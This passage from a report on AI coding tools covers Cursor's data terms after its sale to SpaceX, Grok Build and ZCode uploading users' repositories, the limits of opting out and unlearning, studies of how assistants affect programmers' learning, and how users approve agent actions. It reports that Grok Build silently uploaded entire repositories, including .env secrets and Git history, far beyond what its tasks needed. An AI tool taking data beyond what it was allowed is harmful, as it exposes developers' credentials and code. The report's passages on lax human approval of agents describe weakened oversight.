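The same words may mean something different under a new owner. Cursor's promise for Privacy Mode refers to training "by Cursor", whereas GitHub's terms explicitly extend a user's opt-out to its affiliates. Cursor's wording probably means it can't avoid its promise by handing the data to SpaceXAI, but a company with confidential code may want that in writing. The documents also change often. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the date on Cursor's separate privacy policy changed from September 29 to October 11.

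The Information published a report headlined *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation is evidence that staff took the possibility seriously, but not that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

OpenAI announced on August 28, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

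OpenAI competes with SpaceX, so it also had commercial reasons to leave. Its concern about its terms is still relevant to training, because records of Cursor sessions contain the models' answers as well as users' code. If SpaceXAI trained Grok on answers from OpenAI's models, Grok would be learning from a competitor's model, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's announcement doesn't accuse Cursor of this.

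Three days after the sale closed, Cursor began to offer its own code hosting service, Origin. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported that Cursor had turned Origin on by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. Developers can connect GitHub repositories and have them appear in Origin. The question of code at rest therefore applies to Cursor too, since a company that hosts repositories may hold files its assistant has never opened.

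### The uploads by Grok Build and ZCode

In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was copying entire repositories to cloud storage the company controlled. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task required. The code it needed to send for inference can't explain an upload of this size.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* criticized SpaceXAI for uploading developers' files without asking or telling them. The uploads included .env files, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, and the Git history, which records earlier versions of the code. Deleting an uploaded key doesn't make it safe again, because someone may already have copied it. Axios therefore noted that affected developers might have to replace their credentials.

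The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, without users installing an update. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reports that on July 13 another researcher, CereLab, traced this to a setting that SpaceXAI had changed on its own servers. The company could in theory change it back the same way.

SpaceXAI first responded that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention agreements. Musk said the company would delete everything users had uploaded until then. SpaceXAI later said it had switched off default retention for all Grok Build users on July 12 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It also published the source code of the tool that runs on developers' machines, so outsiders can check what the tool is built to send, but not what the company has kept or deleted on its servers.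 Axios found it unclear how many users were affected and whether anyone had accessed the data.

None of these reports shows that SpaceXAI trained a model on the uploaded repositories. The Pragmatic Engineer noted that Git history could be useful for training, which would give the company a motive, but a debugging feature or careless design could also have caused the uploads. The incident is good evidence that code was sent and stored. Researchers can detect uploads by monitoring network traffic, but they can't observe training from outside the company.

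A similar dispute followed in September over ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The company apologized and disabled some features after reports that the tool had tried to upload local repositories (Abdullahi, 2026, *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns*). Again, the reports don't establish that any of the code was used to train a model.

### What a later opt-out can't undo

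An opt-out works from the day the user chooses it. In its terms, GitHub promises not to "collect or use" the user's inputs and outputs for training after that. This could be read as covering records that GitHub collected earlier and hasn't yet used, but in its own summary of the terms, GitHub promises only to stop collecting. Anthropic's promise is clearer. According to *Does Anthropic train on your data*, a guide to the company's policies, turning the setting off keeps both old and new chats out of future training, but it doesn't affect training runs already started or models already released.

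The effect of opting out late depends on how soon the vendor trains. In a live cycle like the one Cursor described for Composer, a session could affect the weights within about five hours, before the developer had heard of the opt-out setting. If a vendor stores sessions for five years, it could train several models on the same session, and opting out in the second year would still keep that session out of later models.

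A vendor can delete a stored session, but removing its effect from the weights is much harder. For example, in the single-weight toy model from the explanation of training, one record with an input of 3 and a right answer of 6 raised the weight from 1 to 1.18. Suppose the vendor then trains the model on a second record, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 2. The model predicts 2.36, so the gradient is 1.44 and, with the same step size of 0.01, the weight falls to 1.1656.

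Suppose the user behind the first record asks the vendor to remove it. The obvious method is to subtract the 0.18 that this record added:

1.1656 − 0.18 = 0.9856

But a model trained only on the second record would still have a weight of 1, because it would have predicted 2 correctly from the start. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because the first record also affected the second update. In a real model, many thousands of updates may follow, each changing billions of weights and combining many users' records.

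The reliable way to remove a record's effect is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it and repeat the training without it, which a vendor is unlikely to do for one developer. Methods that make a finished model unlearn something take less computation, but the attempts to make small models forget deprecated functions damaged some behavior worth keeping. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that users can request deletion of their personal data, but that these rights have limits and are complex to apply to a training dataset.

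### Can a model repeat private code?

Training text can influence a model's weights without being recoverable from them. Anthropic correctly explains that its models don't store text like a database and can't look up their training data after training, but this doesn't rule out repeating it. Next-token training raises the probability of the text that the model trains on, and if the probability of each token in a passage becomes high enough, the model can write out the whole passage.

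Small differences in the probability a model gives each correct next token greatly change how often it reproduces a passage. At 99% per token, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). At 90%, it will do so only about once in 200 attempts. The model is likely to reach 99% on a licence notice that appears at the top of thousands of files. It usually won't on a function from one developer's session, unless the function resembles a lot of other code, in which case repeating it reveals little.

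GitHub warns in its terms that output may resemble code in the training data, and it makes the user responsible for checking whether that output needs a licence. In 2022, developers filed a class-action lawsuit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot reproduced code in breach of open-source licences, according to Tessl's *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default*. That case concerned public code, but a model trained on interaction data could also reproduce code that its owners never published.

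Vendors try to reduce the risk before training. Heise reports that GitHub filters out API keys, passwords and personal data. Anthropic separates sessions from the user's ID and filters sensitive data. Filters can detect an access key that starts with a standard prefix much more easily than a confidential pricing formula, which looks like any other code. A company whose product depends on an unpublished algorithm has more reason to opt out before the first session than whoever wrote the torch.norm correction, which contains nothing secret.

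### What the law requires

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, but it doesn't always have to ask first. One possible basis is consent, which requires an active choice, so a setting that is on by default wouldn't count. Another is legitimate interest, where the company argues that it has a good reason to use the data and that people's rights don't outweigh it.

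For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. This fits an opt-out default because users have a right to object, but the company doesn't need their agreement beforehand. GitHub accepts that its interest must not override users' rights, but regulators and courts would have to decide whether it does in this case.

The GDPR also protects only information about identifiable people. A session may contain names in comments, email addresses in the Git history or customer records in a test file, and an entire log may count as personal data if it is linked to an account. A function that scales vectors usually isn't personal data once the vendor has separated it from its author. If the function is a trade secret, its owner must rely on other laws and on the contract with the vendor. According to Onyx Digital, it is similarly unsettled in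 South Africa whether records of someone's work in a code editor count as personal information.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024 and applicable from 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The law doesn't require vendors to ask for permission, so they can comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out default. The torch.norm developer could learn from a summary that a model's training data included sessions from coding tools, but not whether it included Monday's session.

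## Experiments on what programmers learn while using an assistant

A developer who corrects torch.norm, an outdated PyTorch function, learns the same thing whether or not the vendor's terms allow it to train on that session. To study what programmers learn, researchers give an assistant to some and not to others, and then test everyone.

A fair experiment needs random assignment and a later test without the assistant. The task also has to require new knowledge, because an experienced programmer can finish a familiar task without learning anything.

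### Learning a new Python library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) met these conditions, except that they tested participants immediately after the task. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants, but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts one job, such as a download, and works on others while it waits. Most participants were professional or freelance developers, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

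Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and Shen and Tamkin told them all to finish as fast as they could. They wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled the error if a record was missing. Everyone had instructions with examples and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

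Shen and Tamkin needed several pilot studies to stop the control group, who had no assistant, from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the group used it, and in the second about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because with five, people with the assistant could finish more tasks than the control group in the time allowed and so encounter more of the concepts in the quiz.

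In the main study, the assistant group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the control group would outscore a random member of the assistant group about 70% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.010), but with only 52 people, the results are consistent with effects ranging from roughly 0.2 (small) to 1.3 (very large).

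The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time (p = 0.391). Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant saved time in the last pilot, which had 20 people, but the control group in that pilot struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study.

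The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by resolving its own errors. The median participant ran into three errors in the control group and one in the group with an assistant. Some errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling an asynchronous function without "await", the keyword that makes the program wait for the result. Correcting that mistake requires understanding a concept that the quiz also tested. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately, which would require giving some participants more errors to solve than others.

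### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted assistant users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
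| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid | Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The people who delegated everything were the fastest. The seven who asked only about concepts took just 2.5 minutes longer on average and scored far higher on the quiz. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so the extra time alone doesn't seem to have helped.

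The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control group. This is only weak evidence that an assistant does no harm to people who ask for explanations, because participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, and might have scored above average without an assistant too. They should be compared with similar people in the control group, but nobody can identify those people because they had no assistant to use. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A better test would randomly assign people to a way of using the assistant.

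A larger set of experiments outside programming shows that such comparisons can mislead. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. They lost the assistant without warning after at most 10 to 15 minutes, and everyone then solved three more problems alone.

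In the first fractions experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying answers. In the second experiment they used a pretest without AI instead, and the gap was smaller, with scores of 71% against 77% (d = 0.20). In reading, the scores were 76% against 89% (d = 0.42).

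Participants who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems. The rates were 20% against 11% in the first experiment and 8% against 1% in the reading experiment. The smaller difference in the second experiment, 10% against 7%, could be chance. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. But participants faced no penalty for skipping, and they took the tests right after they lost the assistant, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

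In the second experiment, people who said they mostly used the assistant to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This resembles the pattern among Trio learners. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference, and these people were probably better at fractions or more motivated, although the pretest showed no significant differences between the groups. The people who asked for hints, or about Trio's concepts, may have differed from the others in the same way.

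### Does the gap last?

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested students right after a task and again 48 hours later. They analysed the results of 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, who had up to 30 minutes to solve three C programming problems. Some had ChatGPT, and the others had Google search with its AI features turned off.

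The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the search group 69%. But on ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the search group. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap must have arisen during the session. Right afterwards, 85% of the search group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, but only 48% of the ChatGPT group could.

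Some of the questions were about details of the submitted programs, and people remember code better if they wrote it themselves. The students also answered the same questions both times. The experiment therefore shows that the ChatGPT group remembered less about this work, but not that they would do worse on a new problem. They also spent less time on the work, about 16 minutes compared with 24. In a real course, a student could use the eight minutes saved to practice something else.

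A longer experiment with younger beginners found no harm to learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. The course had ten sessions over three weeks, with 45 exercises. Half the children could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for generating code, and they completed 1.15 times as many exercises as the other half and scored 1.8 times as high on them. On a test without Codex right after the training, the two groups did about equally well. A week later, the Codex group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

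With about 35 children per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.67. It could easily have missed a small harm or benefit, but it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the Trio experiment.

The exercises may explain why Codex did no harm. After writing each program, with or without Codex, the children had to modify the code by hand. A child who had accepted Codex's program without reading it would have had trouble modifying it, but the Codex group modified code as well as the others. Children who had done better on a pretest in Scratch, a language made of visual blocks, benefited most. Among them, those with Codex did significantly better a week later than those without it.

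*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 learners in total. On average, learners with AI did slightly better on exams than those without it (g = 0.14, where g is much the same measure as d), but the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.47. Learners with AI did much better than the others when they could keep using it in the exam (g = 0.76). When the exam barred it, the effect was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.36 to 0.24.

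The figure for exams without AI is the relevant one for programming skill, and it is consistent with moderate harm, a small benefit or no effect. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and all ten appeared before 2026. Many also took place in courses lasting weeks, where students had lessons and exercises besides the assistant. The Trio experiment measured only what people learn from less than an hour of work when they are trying to finish quickly. Those conditions are closer to a working day than to a programming course, so its result doesn't contradict the exam figure.

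### When an agent edits the code

The Trio participants used a chat window and had to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Today's coding agents could complete both coding tasks from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from an agent, because it requires less involvement.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compares a coding agent with a chatbot in an experiment with 54 computer science students. The students had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The researchers didn't include a group without AI because they thought a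 ban would be too hard to enforce.

Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. Agent users did much worse (d > 0.80). Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their website with only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers' analysis suggests that agent users' better starting code offset their weaker understanding of it.

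Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from learning a skill that carries over to other code. Their experiment tested only understanding, and only on the same day. The result is still useful for thinking about agents, because people often have to change code an agent wrote for them.

Agent users who reviewed the agent's edits still scored lower on average than the chatbot group. The seven who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who at some point let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the seven had also done better on a background quiz. About 79% of all prompts to the agent were requirements copied from the task description.

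The students seem to have noticed the effect. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and those who rated it higher also tended to score higher. In the Trio experiment too, the assistant group said they had learned less. This is more encouraging than the psychological research on practice, in which learners often don't notice that they are learning little. But the students still preferred the agent for new tasks because it was quick and easy.

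### Assistants that make users think

If people learn less because the assistant does the thinking, the assistant could be designed to make them think more. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling application with React, a JavaScript framework they had not used professionally.

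Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 26. One group worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cursor without restrictions. The third used the same model but had to explain how its code worked before inserting it. GPT-4o graded each explanation. If an explanation was too shallow, the participant received guiding questions and had to try again. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass.

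The two AI groups built about equally good applications, but the group that had to explain the code took 65 minutes on average, compared with 48 for the group with unrestricted AI. Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and planted a bug in each participant's code by removing "await" and the step that undid a failed enrolment. The bug made a course appear on the student's schedule but vanish when the page reloaded. Within 30 minutes, 16 of the 26 people who had explained their code fixed it, compared with 6 of the 26 who had unrestricted AI and 18 in the group without AI.

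The last figure is a poor baseline because the group without AI had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so most of them probably had less code to search. The comparison between the two AI groups is better, but the explanations may have prepared people for this particular bug. The standard prompt included the question "How does it handle state updates?", and the bug was a faulty state update, in which the screen changed without waiting for the database. A bug in an unrelated part of the application would better test whether explaining the code improves general understanding. The test also came immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

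*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial in which 54 learners practised algorithms with an ordinary chatbot, with a model acting as a teacher, or with AI Cosmos, a system that places the same model in a learning scenario with tools for writing, running and debugging code. After practising an algorithm, they attempted another problem on the same idea, with help only if they needed it. A week later they took a contest-style test on two unseen problems that required variants or combinations of what they had practised.

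The AI Cosmos group improved most, both among learners who started with low scores and among those who started with high ones. This is better evidence of transfer than a quiz about code the learner has just submitted. But each group had only 17 to 19 people. All three groups used AI, so the trial can help choose between tutoring designs but can't show whether any of them is better than practising alone.

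Outside programming, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and others in which high school students practised maths with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Some commercial products now have similar features, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and a learning mode in Claude Code, but none of these trials tested them. A feature that users can switch off may also help less than one that researchers enforce, since 72% of the people who had to explain their code found it annoying or an obstacle at first.

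### Do programmers still need these skills?

One student in the website experiment asked why anyone should learn all this if AI can build the site. Sankaranarayanan recounts that industry leaders have called English "the new programming language". Programming has moved from assembly language, which is close to the machine, to more readable languages such as Python, so giving instructions in English looks like the next step. On this view, testing programmers without an assistant is like testing accountants without a calculator, and a low score doesn't matter in practice.

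This is a fair objection to some of the tests, since few developers will suffer because they can't recall a line of code from two days ago. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI query or web search can easily correct syntax errors, and they expect remembering syntax to become less important. In the website experiment, students' prior knowledge of web programming made no clear difference to the quality of the site they built with an agent.

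Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need them to supervise code that AI writes. Maier and colleagues similarly argue that as developers spend more time reviewing code, they need more of the reasoning that students can avoid by relying on AI. The planted React bug illustrates this need, because the application looked normal until someone reloaded the page. Participants who had used unrestricted AI mostly searched the visible parts of the interface instead of the code that fetched the data.

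But those participants had to work without AI, and developers usually don't. A current agent could probably find a missing "await" from a short description of the symptom. The experiment shows that people depended on their assistant, but not that depending on it would hurt them while they still had it.

The argument about review needs different evidence, because none of these trials tested whether programmers who understood more also caught more of an assistant's mistakes. Researchers could plant errors in an agent's output that the automated tests miss, then compare how often programmers with different levels of skill notice them. The nearest evidence is an experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Sankaranarayanan, in which AI made correct answers 19 percentage points less likely on a task beyond the model's abilities. That experiment dates from 2023, when models were much weaker, and did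 not involve programming.

Even so, better models won't remove every decision that requires understanding. Suppose an agent writes a function that scales vectors to length one by dividing each vector by its length. Given a vector of zeros, the function would divide by zero. It could stop with an error, return the zeros unchanged or produce invalid numbers, and the right choice depends on what the developer wants the rest of the program to do. A good agent may ask, but a developer who doesn't understand the question can't give a useful answer. Knowing that torch.linalg.norm has replaced torch.norm doesn't help with this, and the agent can look that up anyway. The case for learning concepts is therefore stronger than for memorizing function names.

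It is also becoming harder to tell from finished code who has these skills. In the website experiment, students with a weak background who used the agent submitted sites as good as those of stronger students, but understood them less. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to practise more and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which ones qualified for in-person competitions that ban AI. The records fit the idea that these competitions admit people who use AI to support practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. But nobody assigned the users to either approach, and those who qualified may have been more talented or determined from the start.

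## How users change over months of use

Most experiments on learning with an assistant last an afternoon, but programmers use assistants for months or years, long enough to get better at using them and to form habits. Usage records cover these longer periods, though they are better evidence of what changed than of why it changed.

### Do long-time users get better results?

Anthropic (2026) examined about a million conversations from one week in February 2026 for signs that people get better at using AI tools with experience. Conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else's.

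Some of that gap could come from the tasks people bring. Anthropic therefore used fixed effects, a statistical method that compares users only within the same narrow type of task and then averages the differences. This example with invented figures has just two types of task:

| | Newer users | Long-time users |
|---|---|---|
| Success at writing tests | 80% | 83% |
| Success at finding bugs | 60% | 63% |
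| Share of conversations about tests | 50% | 60% |
| Overall success | 70% | 75% |

The overall gap is 5 points, but within each task it is only 3. The other 2 points arise because long-time users do more of the easier task. In Anthropic's data, comparing users within tasks also reduced the gap from about 5 points to about 3. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the kind of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points, so these factors don't explain it either.

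A category such as finding bugs contains both easy and hard bugs. If long-time users bring the assistant harder ones, the method understates their advantage. If they have learned which bugs not to give it, some of the gap comes from choosing tasks well, which is also part of being skilled with the tool.

The bigger problem is that less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom half succeed 76% of the time and half 64%, for an average of 70%. If 45 of the more successful users and 10 of the less successful ones remain after six months, the average rises to about 74%, although nobody has improved. The earliest users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. To measure learning, it would have to follow the same people from their first week and compare them with newcomers using the same model.

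Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, but it couldn't tell from the conversation whether the code still worked the next day. Much of the sample had nothing to do with programming. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, 35% of conversations were for computer and mathematical tasks, and 42% were personal. The gap of 3 to 5 points is consistent with people learning to use an assistant, but it isn't an estimate of how much programmers learn.

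### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has more direct evidence about programmers, although it is now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from early 2025 in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or barred for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers mostly used Cursor and the Claude models of the time.

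Inexperience with the tool didn't seem to be the reason for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer worked faster with AI.

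AI can also appear to save more time because developers have become slower without it. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour with or without AI, and a year later it still takes an hour with AI but 75 minutes without. The experiment would then measure a 20% saving, although the developer had become no better at using the tool. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and data from one developer isn't enough to settle it.

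The trial also shows why developers' impressions of their own progress are unreliable. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. By that estimate, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 149 minutes without it, but the real figure was about 100. Today's models are much better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but it is no easier for developers to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

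Users' knowledge of the task may matter more than how long they have used the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

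This expertise needn't be in programming. An accountant who had never used Python, but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce, would count as an expert. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

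The ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less knowledgeable. But the result is plausible, and it suggests that skill with the tool can't entirely replace knowledge of the subject. If people learn less about a new library when an assistant does the work, as Shen and Tamkin found, heavy use could weaken the knowledge that makes an assistant useful. Testing this would require tracking the same people's knowledge and results for months.

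Over the seven months of the Claude Code study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Users may have learned to prevent bugs with better instructions, but the models were also improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much a new model can contribute. In this pilot, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure unaided skill. But a developer who switched from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 could mistake the gain for personal progress.

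### Two years of editor logs

Users can change by getting better results, or by working differently without getting better or worse. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used the company's AI Assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers about how AI had changed their work. The table shows the average change per month in each monthly count, next to the survey answers on the nearest topic.

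| Recorded action | AI users | Non-users | Surveyed developers who noticed an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82.3% (productivity) |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% (editing their code) |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% (using outside code) |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% (switching context) |

By the end of the two years, the trend in monthly typing had risen by about 13,500 characters for AI users and about 1,700 for non-users. AI users also revised more of what they wrote, adding about 17 deletions for every 100 characters they added to their monthly typing, compared with about 10 for non-users. The number of debugger starts showed no clear trend, although it fell slightly among non-users.

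Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's routines in ways they often don't notice. About half of the surveyed developers saw no change in how often they edited code or switched context. This is understandable for switching, since the trend adds up to only about seven extra switches per working day after two years. But the survey and the logs covered different people, so they can't show that any individual misjudged their own habits. METR's trial is better evidence of such misjudgment, since it compared the same developers' estimates with their actual times.

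The logs are also weak evidence that AI caused the changes. The trend begins before ChatGPT existed, and people counted as AI users if they were using the assistant regularly by April 2024, so some of the growth may have come before they started. Comparing each person's months before and after first use would have been more informative. The AI users were more active in general, and some of the non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser or an assistant from another company.

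### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

Users of coding agents have different things to get used to, because they spend less time typing and more time deciding what to allow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's measurements of this in Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

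Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Under that interpretation, the change would be tool skill. But people may also stop checking because it is dull and rarely finds a problem. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in sessions and compare how often new and experienced users stop them. People who distrust agents are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

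According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of approval prompts. Reading each prompt takes time and nearly always ends in approval, so users have little reason to read carefully. Anthropic says its auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default on most plans. The figures from early 2026 are therefore out of date. A new user may now let the agent run freely because of the default setting, without having gained any trust or skill.

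*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found that careful code reviewers weren't necessarily careful about approving an agent's actions. A developer might read every line of a code change and still approve, without checking, the command that installs a new package.

Programming experience seems to encourage closer supervision of agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers who had at least three years of professional experience. The developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex tasks for themselves. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core and occasional contributors to software projects, using 6,819 accepted changes made by agents. Core developers mostly delegated documentation and tests,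 and suggested alternative solutions when reviewing. Occasional contributors delegated more kinds of work and were more likely to merge a change before all checks were complete. Both studies concern experience with programming or a project, so they can't show whether months of using an agent make anyone more careful.

Comments in published code suggest that people also ask AI tools for different things over time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) covers 35,361 comments that credit an AI tool, written between December 2022 and March 2026. Writing new code remained the most common use, but its share fell, while improving existing code and getting help with concepts became more common. Use may really have changed, or developers may have stopped crediting AI for routine code once using it that way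 became normal, which would produce the same trend.

The best evidence that agents themselves change people's work comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms that adopted assistants and agents at different times. It compared changes in firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period in firms that hadn't yet adopted it, which removes trends that affect all firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give, but it suggests that when one developer delegates more, colleagues do some of the extra checking.

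### Developers who decline to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools now saved developers time instead of slowing them down. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

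The trial had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) believes the real savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest, AI would save 15% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

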